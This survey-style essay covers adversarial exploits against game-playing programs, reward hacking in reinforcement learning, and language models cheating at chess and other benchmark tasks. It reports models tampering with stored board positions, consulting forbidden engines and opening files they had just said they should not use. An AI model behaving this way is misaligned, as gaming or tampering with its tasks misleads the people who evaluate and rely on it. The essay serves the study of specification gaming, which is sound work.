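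In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including this one after KataGo had trained with it for longer. They wanted a program that wouldn't make losing blunders a human would avoid, and that couldn't be beaten by an opponent trained with little computing power.

For one of their own defences, the researchers trained KataGo until it could resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They did this for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it wouldn't lose its skill at ordinary Go as the simulated runner had lost its skill against ordinary blockers.

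The other defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals.

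The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
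| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier position then forbids the capture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

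After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the adversaries from the earlier rounds. The separately trained adversary still won most games at 512 visits, with less than 5% as much training as KataGo. But it almost never won at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder. In this arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that the defence doesn't work well against new attacks. The cyclic attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. These versions seem to have been separate problems for KataGo, though a human would hardly find one more difficult than another.

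The vision transformer's result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the weakness. The transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits even to the original adversary, which had never played it before. The researchers think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program whose only opponent has the same weakness is unlikely to discover it. They didn't test this directly, and they don't rule out that a much larger transformer would do better.

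*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a varied collection of situations in which an existing agent does badly. This is faster than training an adversary and works with any type of agent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses adversaries to test whether a model that generates game moves has learned the rules. One adversary always picks the legal move that makes the model most likely to reply with an illegal one. Another picks legal moves at random. As with the robots that lay still, the comparison helps show whether the model fails only under a deliberate attack or in any unfamiliar game.

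### Rare positions and worst-case strength

KataGo's record against normal opponents puts it well above any human, but it loses to a strategy that a novice could learn to stop. Self-play did not prevent this weakness, even though each player in Go is always trying to beat the other. The poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested had a similar gap between average and worst-case strength, so the problem is probably not specific to Go.

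An ordinary rating can't reveal such a gap if the losing positions are rare. Suppose they arise in one game in 100,000 and the program loses all of those games. Against an otherwise equal opponent, it would win 49.9995% of games instead of 50%. Rare positions also seldom come up in self-play, so the program gets little training in how to handle them.

Arguably, a weakness hardly matters if the positions that expose it almost never arise in normal play. KataGo's history gives this some support. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and analysed games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games can still rely on most of its advice.

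But how often these positions arise depends on the opponent. Pelrine could create them in almost every game because he knew what to aim for. Their rarity in normal play protected KataGo only until somebody found the weakness and published it. After that, KataGo's win rate against ordinary opponents did not predict how it would do against opponents who tried to exploit the weakness.

The attacks need a victim that stays the same and a lot of training, which was about a million games for the adversary. A program that kept learning during the contest might adapt. Other training methods, including those behind the best programs for poker and the board game Stratego, aim more directly for a policy that can't be exploited. Neither group tested its attack on a program trained this way.

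### How self-play can go in circles

Idealised self-play leads to a policy that nobody can exploit, but an agent that always trains against its latest version may never reach one. Suppose such an agent starts by always playing rock. Its next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, so the agent seems to be improving constantly, even though it has returned to its original strategy.

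The usual correction is to keep the old versions and train against all of them. A policy that always plays scissors then no longer counts as an improvement, because it loses to the old version that plays rock. Over time, the collection approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors, a mix that no opponent can exploit.

Old versions are less useful as opponents if the agent already beats most of them, so prioritised fictitious self-play selects opponents according to the agent's results against them. For example, suppose the agent loses 10%, 50% and 90% of its games against three old versions. If the chance of selecting each version is proportional to the agent's loss rate against it, the agent plays them in 7%, 33% and 60% of its games.

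Even this only covers strategies that some earlier version has used. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot once learned to lose health at the start of a match, which baited other copies into attacking too aggressively. The bot learned to counter the trick through further self-play. It couldn't learn to counter an early magic wand this way, because no copy had ever bought one.

### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

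*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) notes that self-play alone produced strong programs for backgammon and Go but wasn't enough for StarCraft. For AlphaStar, DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents with different roles.

The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to use in the end, one for each of StarCraft's three races. They trained against themselves and all the other agents in the league. A main exploiter trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. It didn't need to beat any other opponent. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared across the whole league.

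A main exploiter is trained much like an adversarial policy, but its strategy then becomes part of the victim's training. Suppose a main agent neglects its defences early in the game. An exploiter learns to attack immediately and starts winning. DeepMind then adds a frozen copy of the exploiter to the league, and the main agent has to learn to survive the attack. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a main exploiter joined the league once it had won often enough or trained for a set time.

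The exploiter then restarted from a network that had learned by imitating human games, so it already knew the basics of StarCraft. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that these resets made the league more varied. Restarting gave an exploiter the chance to find a different strategy, when it might otherwise have kept refining the same early attack. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft program, infers that AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with a main agent within a single training period, even though the main agent never restarted.

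The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go followed a similar pattern, and new adversaries could still beat the resulting program. A league has more variety because several exploiters search for weaknesses at once and their old versions stay in it. This may make its main agents harder to exploit, but they could still have weaknesses.

Leagues also take a lot of time and hardware to train. The TStarBot-X team found that one training period for its exploiters would take more than 10 days with AlphaStar's settings. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaStar trained for 44 days on about 3,000 GPUs. A game studio can't easily wait that long, because its designers may change the game every day and the agents then have to train again.

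### Ubisoft's Minimax Exploiter

Bairamian and colleagues, most of them at the game company Ubisoft, tried to make exploiters learn faster. An exploiter that gets a reward only at the end of a match has to work out which of its many actions helped. But the frozen main agent already contains an estimate of how well it is doing at every moment. In a zero-sum game, whatever is bad for the main agent is good for the exploiter. The researchers therefore used this reward:

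r − α × γ × Q_main

r is the ordinary reward from the game, and Q_main is the main agent's estimate of its own prospects after the exploiter's action, assuming the main agent then chooses the reply it rates highest. α sets how much this estimate counts, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The extra term disappears when the match ends.

Suppose a win is worth 10 and a loss −10, and α is 0.01. If the main agent's estimate is 4 after one action by the exploiter and −6 after another, the extra term is about −0.04 for the first and 0.06 for the second. The exploiter learns immediately that the second action looks better.

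This lets an exploiter that can keep the estimate at −6 gain a little more reward the longer it delays winning. The researchers prevent this by subtracting enough that the extra term is never positive. In the example, the two values become about −0.14 and −0.04. The second action is still better by the same amount, but delaying now reduces the exploiter's total reward.

α has to be small because the main agent's estimate can be wrong. In a test on Connect 4, the opponent looked only three moves ahead. An agent that relied entirely on the opponent's estimates failed to learn the game, while one that added a small share of them to the real reward learned faster than an agent that didn't use them.

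The main test used For Honor, a Ubisoft game of sword fights between two players. The researchers used one type of fighter, the Warden, which had 36 possible actions. The game ran on a single machine, and the learning programs used two GPUs. The first main agent had already learned to win at least 85% of its fights against the game's scripted opponent. An exploiter then had to win 85% of its fights against the frozen main agent before it joined the league. The main agent had to reach the same win rate against every opponent in the league before the next exploiter could start.

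In a little over 100 hours, the league with the Minimax Exploiter produced 16 successful exploiters, and the league with ordinary exploiters produced 13. The researchers also ran two leagues whose exploiters had hand-written rewards, one for hitting the opponent and the other for avoiding hits. The best main agent from each of the four leagues then fought each of the others in 1,000 duels.

| Main agent from the league with | Wins against the Minimax league's main agent |
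|---|---|
| Exploiters rewarded for hitting | 34% |
| Exploiters rewarded for avoiding hits | 30% |
| Ordinary exploiters | 20% |

The main agent from the Minimax league clearly beat all the others. The number of exploiters doesn't fully explain this. The league that rewarded avoiding hits could produce more exploiters in 24 hours than the ordinary league, but its main agent lost 67% of its duels against the ordinary league's main agent. Training against some exploiters evidently improves a main agent more than training against others.

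The experiment covered only one type of fighter, and the researchers compared only the best run of each league. They also didn't train a new adversary against the final main agents, so it isn't clear how exploitable the winner was. The method may have particular trouble with weaknesses like KataGo's. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed high until just before it lost its ring, so an exploiter guided by those estimates would have received lower rewards for almost every step of the successful attack.

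## Winning through the scoring or the game engine

The adversaries that beat KataGo exploited a weakness in one opponent, but a program can also exploit a gap in the rules, scoring or software, which can work against almost any opponent. In 1981, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University entered a national tournament of the space war game Traveller with a fleet that his program EURISKO had helped design. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, but most of its opponents surrendered within minutes.

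### EURISKO's fleets

In the tournament's version of the game, Trillion Credit Squadron, each player has a trillion credits to spend on warships. Lenat (1983) estimates in *EURISKO* that a ship has about 50 features to decide, such as the thickness of its armour, with about ten options for each. That makes roughly 10^50 possible ship designs, and a fleet can contain up to 100 different ones. The battles need few tactics, so the better fleet usually wins.

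Lenat described the game to EURISKO in 146 hand-written concepts and gave it a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program altered the fleet at random, simulated a battle between two versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these differences into rules, such as "more armour is better", and checked the rules against earlier battles. If several rules still fitted, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. It then used the remaining rules to guide its next changes to the fleet.

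The fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. The typical opponent had about 20 ships, each with one huge gun and little armour. Lenat gives these approximate numbers for a typical battle:

| Exchanges of fire | EURISKO's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

The game's makers had used a mathematical model to look for the best fleet and concluded that it was about 20 very large ships. In the first exchange, the opponent sank about 15 ships, three quarters of a normal fleet but less than a sixth of EURISKO's. EURISKO's fleet finished off the opponent in the fifth exchange.

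EURISKO also exploited small details of the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. After the first hit, a ship had 100 people left and still had enough to fight as before.

Another loophole came from a simulated battle in which one side's last survivor was a lifeboat that the enemy couldn't hit. EURISKO added a tiny, very agile ship of this kind to the fleet, and a ship that could destroy one if an opponent brought it. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if he started to lose, he would leave only the unhittable ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and begin the battle again, as often as necessary. The rules allowed this, and the opponent surrendered without fighting.

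The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat reports that they banned repairs. Doug Housman, who ran tournament games, had proposed such a ban in a draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982). He also suggested that a roll of 12 should always hit even a small fighter. Because some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result, he proposed limiting missiles, which cost and weighed nothing.

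Many of EURISKO's rules no longer worked, but a more general rule, to choose a design just short of the most extreme, still did. Most ships in the new fleet were very fast and had no armour. The fleet won again, and the last opponent resigned without firing a shot. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, George Johnson (1984) quotes Lenat as saying that the organisers then asked him not to compete again and told him they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

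### How much of the win was EURISKO's

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he read through the results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He says the program came up with all the innovative designs, but neither of them could have won alone. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum post, thinks Lenat probably won the tournament himself and used EURISKO for simulations that would have been tedious to do by hand.

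At least one person found the main idea without EURISKO. Lenat says that a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981. Housman writes that the winners that year were "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles. He doesn't name EURISKO, but its ships were probably among them, because *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a copy of the fleet list, describes the 75 ships of the main class as armoured planetoids.

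Housman's draft is useful because it doesn't come from Lenat. Most of the other evidence does, including much of George Johnson's article. The 1982 victory is especially hard to check. In *Eurisko and TCS*, Pete asked other Traveller players for a list of the second fleet, and nobody in the thread had one. They also disagreed about which rules had applied. One pointed out that no published rule explains the well-known story that the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships to avoid a penalty. Lenat doesn't mention the story in his 1983 account of the tournament.

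According to LessWrong, nobody outside the project had EURISKO's code or technical specifications until Lenat died in 2023. Enthusiasts have since found source code in public archives, but the title of their announcement, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?)*, suggests they weren't sure it included the Traveller part. Unless that part turns up, nobody can rerun the original program to see what it would find without Lenat's help.

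Lenat wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about real naval warfare, and EURISKO won it for him, so he didn't regard the loopholes as a failure. The organisers, however, hadn't intended their rules to allow what EURISKO did.

One of EURISKO's rules also exploited the program's own scoring system. Every concept in the program had a "worth" of up to 1,000, which was supposed to rise as the concept proved useful. George Johnson reports that Lenat noticed a new rule whose worth kept climbing. The rule searched for the concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator, but did nothing useful.

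### When the score rewards the wrong thing

*AI Finds A Way*, the collection of surprising cases by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, separates faults in the reward from faults in the software. A faulty reward encourages behaviour its designers didn't want, so researchers usually have to rewrite it. Faulty software lets an agent reach a sensible goal by a route its designers thought impossible or never thought of, and researchers usually have to block that route.

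The best-known faulty reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. *Faulty reward functions* (2016) describes how OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

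Given enough time, a loop like this earns more points than completing any course with a finite number of points. Suppose the whole course is worth 900 points and circling earns 30 points every 10 seconds. After five minutes, the circling boat also has 900 points, and it can keep scoring.

DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners to explain a risk of reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to its goal. Shaping makes learning easier but can change which policy is best. Researchers can avoid this with a reward of the form

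γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a number that measures progress in a situation, s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is the distance covered along the course in metres and γ is 1. A boat gains 50 points when it moves 50 metres forward and loses them when it comes back, so it earns nothing from a full circle, however often it repeats it.

The designers of the CoastRunners score had written it for people, who know that a race ends at the finish line, so it didn't work this way. The layout of the course also mattered. *AI Finds A Way* suggests that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. Anyone reading only the scoring rules could easily have missed the problem.

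Agents in SMAC's small StarCraft II battles found a similar loop. The researchers rewarded them for reducing enemy soldiers' health or shields, but the shields of the Protoss race recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's creators, recalls that the agents stopped killing Protoss soldiers when they had the chance and instead let the shields recover, then damaged them again.

Suppose an agent earns one point for each point of damage it does to an enemy with 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing the enemy immediately earns 150 points. If the agent instead strips the shield ten times, letting it recover in between, it earns 500 points before damaging the enemy's health. The researchers later closed this loophole. One way to do so would be to subtract a point for every shield point the enemy regains, so that each cycle earns nothing overall.

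NetHack is harder to repair. In this text-based game from 1987, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface, which players call ascending. Agents do this so rarely that they would learn nothing if they were rewarded only for ascending, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

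These agents were probably avoiding danger, because deeper levels have stronger monsters and a dead character stops earning points. The organisers could have awarded more points for each new level, but an agent might then have rushed downstairs without learning to survive. Agents trained on any such score are training on a substitute for ascending.

Exploration rewards can fail too. Peter Whidden trained an agent on Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which useful rewards may be tens of thousands of actions apart. To make the agent explore, he rewarded it for every screen that didn't closely match one it had already seen. It quickly left the first room, then got stuck in the starting town. Whidden found it standing near moving water, flowers and people, which kept producing new combinations on the screen. The agent could earn rewards more easily by watching them than by walking to the next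 town. He then required each screen to differ more from earlier ones, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

People watching an agent can spot many of these problems, but a score based on their judgments has its own faults. In one experiment, people compared short videos of a simulated robot and chose the one in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

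### When the software permits too much

SMAC also had a software fault, separate from the predictable battles that later led researchers to doubt it as a test of skill. Jakob Foerster, another of its creators, says that the agents' rewards rose steadily in early experiments, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the learning program controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took over and fought for them.

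These experiments used no shaping rewards, so the agents were rewarded only for the result. The researchers had chosen the right goal, but the software let the agents reach it without fighting. The researchers changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in.

In a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), two teams of agents played in a simulated world with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders had a head start. In an early version, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran away forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

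The agents then developed strategies much closer to what the researchers had hoped for. The hiders blocked the doorways of a room with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. When the hiders locked the ramps in place, the seekers moved a box next to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter.

The simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground, so an agent standing on a box could carry it along, which a real person couldn't do. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the playing area at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

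Software that learns to imitate a game can have flaws that no programmer wrote. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to imitate part of the shooter Doom, including the result of each action. They then trained a small agent entirely inside the imitation, which takes less computation than running the real game. The agent scored well, but in some runs it found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing. Its movements could also make a fireball disappear as it began to form.

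The imitation was reliable only in situations similar to its training data. As the agent searched for a better score, it moved into situations where the imitation was wrong in its favour. It could also observe the imitation's internal state, as well as what a player would see. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that a policy learned this way can look good in the imitation and fail in the real game. The obvious test is therefore to run the agent in real Doom, where its movements have no effect on fireballs.

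An agent can also get a false result by changing what its character perceives. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures. *AI Finds A Way* describes agents that sought out drug-induced hallucinations to give the appearance of success. If a program judges success from the screen, it would count a hallucinated goal as a real one. Checking the game's internal records would show which creature was really there.

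Researchers can't always say whether the fault lies in the reward or the software, because some problems can be fixed in either. *AI Finds A Way* notes that the SMAC team could have penalised agents for leaving the controlled area instead of changing the boundary, and the reward would then have seemed to be at fault. Baker and colleagues used both repairs for the hiders who ran away.

### Whether the agents cheat

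George Johnson writes that EURISKO's credit-stealing rule "had learned how to cheat". In everyday use, cheating means knowingly breaking a rule for an advantage. The CoastRunners agent never encountered a rule that boats should finish the race. It had only the score, and circling was the better way to increase it. Similarly, *AI Finds A Way* says that the NetHack agents didn't know their behaviour was undesirable.

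Lenat knew that his plan for the 1981 final was not what the organisers had in mind, though it broke no written rule. Players in Pete's thread still argue about it. One considers the lifeboat tactic far beyond acceptable play, while another replies that organisers have to write their rules tightly or somebody will find a loophole. They are arguing about whether a player should respect the spirit of the rules, which makes sense only if the player can understand that spirit.

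The distinction affects how people can respond. Lenat stopped competing when the organisers asked him to, but a request would have had no effect on the CoastRunners agent, so OpenAI would have had to change its reward, environment or training. Language models that tamper with a game are harder to judge, because they can read instructions and may be able to state the rule they are breaking.

Human speedrunners, who try to finish a game as quickly as possible, also use software faults, for example to pass through a wall and skip part of a level. They know which route the designers intended, and they usually agree in advance which faults a run may use. Many of them can also play the game the normal way, but the CoastRunners agent's results don't show that it could have finished a race if asked to.

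### Whether better search finds more exploits

Other things being equal, a search that tries more of what the software permits should find more of the software's faults. The hide-and-seek experiment fits this, since box surfing appeared only after several rounds of ordinary strategies and takes a sequence of steps that an agent is unlikely to perform by accident.

Other exploits take hardly any search to find. In some of the earliest SMAC experiments, the agents ran off the battlefield because leaving is much easier to learn than fighting as a team. A better learner might have abandoned this exploit, because once its soldiers could win more battles than the built-in AI, handing control to that AI would have reduced its reward. In CoastRunners, circling scores more than racing however well the agent drives, so a better learner would only circle more efficiently. Improving the search therefore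 favours an exploit only where the exploit earns more reward than the best honest play.

The same kind of search also produces strange moves that turn out to be good. The poker program Libratus, which defeated leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of only 100 or 200. These bets were within the ordinary rules of poker, and the game didn't need fixing. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, but professionals have since adopted them, according to Noam Brown, who led the work on the program.

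EURISKO's 1981 fleet combined a good strategy with an exploit of the rules. The strategy, which the game's makers had overlooked, was to build many cheap ships instead of a few expensive ones. The exploit was a crew of 101, which worked only because of the way the rules rounded casualties. A program that judges a fleet by its victories doesn't distinguish between the two, so somebody who knows what the game is meant to represent has to look at how the fleet won.

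Closing one loophole often leaves others. The ban on repairs made EURISKO's unhittable ship almost useless, but the program found a new winning fleet under the revised rules. Enclosing the hide-and-seek area stopped the hiders from running away, but they later found a way to push ramps through the new walls. *AI Finds A Way* advises researchers to keep distrusting a reward even after extensive testing.

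To test whether better agents find more exploits, researchers would have to train weaker and stronger agents on the same flawed game and record how often each uses the flaw.

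## Language models as game players

The CoastRunners agent had only a score to go by. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text, including rule books, commentaries on famous games and arguments about cheating, so it can usually explain what a game's designers intended.

A language model gets its goal from a prompt, such as "win this game", and doesn't have to be trained on the particular game. It has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. Many models can also run commands on a computer, and if the game runs on the same computer, the model can change the game's files.

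### Palisade's chess experiment

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, told seven language models to win a game against the chess engine Stockfish. According to TIME, Stockfish is far stronger than any human or any of the models. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played black and entered their moves through a command line. They also had a scratchpad, a text box for reasoning that the researchers could read.

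The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model in January and February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its trials and won that way in 6%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, tried in 11% but never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers hinted at the possibility, and two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, didn't try at all.

While losing one game, o1-preview wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position in its favour, and Stockfish resigned. The scratchpad shows that the model could distinguish winning from winning fairly, but it doesn't prove that this reasoning caused the tampering.

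The percentages depend partly on when the models were tested. o1-preview had higher rates in early trials, but the researchers left those results out because its rate later dropped, possibly after OpenAI had tightened the model's safeguards. R1's servers were overloaded during the study, so the model had less time for reasoning. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, told TIME that developers often change their models without telling users, so the same test might give different results later.

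Palisade suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning made the models more likely to look for such shortcuts. That can't be the whole explanation, since o1 and o3-mini were reasoning models too.

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to the word "cheating". López quotes his argument in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that the models solved the task with the moves available to them, including rewriting the board. According to López, the most likely explanation is that nobody had properly told the models to keep to legal chess. If they had broken an explicit rule, he would see a real control problem.

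One reply is that people who ask for a win at chess don't normally need to add that the pieces should move legally. But a model that played legally against Stockfish would lose, so it couldn't do what the prompt asked without cheating. The Decoder also reports that the researchers thought the word "powerful" in the prompt was enough to set off o1-preview's tampering.

Every trial used the same impossible task, so the study couldn't show how often the models would tamper with a game they had some chance of winning. Sample size is a weaker objection, because even with only 200 trials, random variation would rarely move a rate of 37% by more than about 7 points.

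### Repeating the test with 2026 models

Dean Valentine ran a similar chess test in September 2026, in which the model could access a chess engine on the computer it was using. Asking the engine for a move during the game counted as cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated his test with 20 games per condition and changed one sentence of the prompt to say that the test measured "chess ability with other players" instead of the ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms".

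OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cheated in 90% of games with the original sentence and 15% with the new one. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 30% to 0%. Twenty games is a small sample, but even Fable's smaller drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the wording had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1% chance that all six games in which Fable cheated used the original prompt.

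The opponent was Stockfish in both versions, so the models cheated less because of how the prompt described the task, not because the game got easier. This at least partly supports the critics of the Palisade study, since someone asked to beat the best algorithms might reasonably think using an engine is allowed.

CheatBench, the researchers' own set of tests, avoids both problems. In its chess and Go games, the model starts from a favourable position against another language model, so it can win honestly. The prompt makes clear that the game is meant to test the model's own play, but a file on the computer explains how to access a strong engine. In some runs, the researchers added a sentence telling the model to do its own work or not to cheat. The table shows how often four models cheated.

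| Model | Ordinary prompt, chess and Go | Told to do its own work, chess only | Told not to cheat, chess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 93% | 73% | 87% |

López's explanation fits Astra, which stopped cheating at chess once it was explicitly instructed not to. It doesn't fit Gemini 3.8 Flash, which still used the engine in most games after the same kind of instruction, and did so from positions it could have won.

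Cheating rates also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Claude Opus 5 never cheated in the board games with its developer's harness, but it cheated in 26% of them with a general-purpose one. A low rate in one kind of task also does not guarantee a low rate in others. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in the board games but cheated every time in five of the other nine categories.

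A model can even break a rule it has just stated. In a CheatBench task on protein design, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted designs, because using them would misrepresent its own abilities, and then opened the file with its next command. Suspecting a test didn't seem to restrain the models either. They cheated in 75% of the runs where they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62% of the other runs.

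Phan and colleagues also have some evidence on whether better agents find more exploits. On four tasks outside games, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and used fewer of those they found. But the models differ in training as well as ability, and in Palisade's study the stronger o1 tampered less than o1-preview.

### When the model can only play

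Game Arena gives models no opportunity to tamper, because they receive the state of a game as text and can reply only with an action. Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, runs it in partnership with Google DeepMind. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition in 2025, in which the models had no tools. The exhibition was a short knockout tournament, so the final rankings come instead from every model playing every other many times, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains.

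*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives full results for models available in February 2026, so the results don't include Astra or other recent releases. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess. A model got the position and the earlier moves in standard notation, but no list of legal moves. If it made an illegal move, it could try three more times before it lost the game.

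In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em. The organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice and swapped the players' seats the second time, which removed much of the luck. The table gives results for nine of the models. The weakest model's chess rating is fixed at 0, so the chess ratings aren't comparable with human ratings.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands |
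|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1,297 | 5.5 |
| o3 | 1,009 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 12.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the best chess player, lost money at poker, while the two Claude models, near the bottom in chess, made a profit. Gemini 3 Pro may have been too cautious. It voluntarily put money into the pot in 55% of hands, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2. But playing more hands isn't enough to make a profit. GPT-5 mini played 90% of them and lost more than it would have by folding every time.

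The ranking also depends on whether you count total winnings or head-to-head results. GPT-5 mini had by far the worst total at poker but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 came third in total winnings, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won heavily against a few models and lost narrowly to others.

The game Werewolf tests persuasion. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and they remove one player each night. During the day, everyone argues and votes on whom to eliminate. The villagers' side includes a seer, who can secretly learn other players' roles. A player's chance of winning depends on its role and its teammates, so the researchers used about 31,500 games to estimate how much each model contributed in each role.

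Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash performed best at Werewolf, both as werewolves and as villagers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their teams when they played the seer, perhaps because they couldn't share what they knew without drawing suspicion. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* credits the two Gemini models with noticing when players' votes contradicted their claims.

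A fixed test has a limited number of questions, and its answers may end up in a model's training data. Once several models answer nearly everything correctly, the test can't distinguish between them. In a head-to-head game, the difficulty rises as the opponents improve, and their choices lead to positions that nobody wrote down in advance. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that language models playing chess were about equal in the opening, where memorised moves help most, and differed more in the middle of the game. Weaker models also attempted more illegal moves as a game went on.

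Poker could also show whether models adapt to their opponents. The models played in sets of 100 hands and could look back at every earlier hand in the set, including cards an opponent had folded. A fixed list of poker problems can't test this, because the opponents have no habits to learn.

A head-to-head rating only compares a model with the others in the pool, which may share its weaknesses. In chess, all the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the organisers ran a second contest from 20 set openings, which produced a similar ranking. Lisý and Bowling trained opponents to exploit poker programs, but nobody did this for the language models, so the models' worst-case strength is unknown.

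General-purpose language models still play chess far worse than a language model trained for it. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes one such model, Queen, which played full games against eight chess engines. Its rating was over 600 points above OpenAI's Sol and over 450 above Gemini. Queen is weaker than the chess network Leela, and the researchers attribute this to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

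### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

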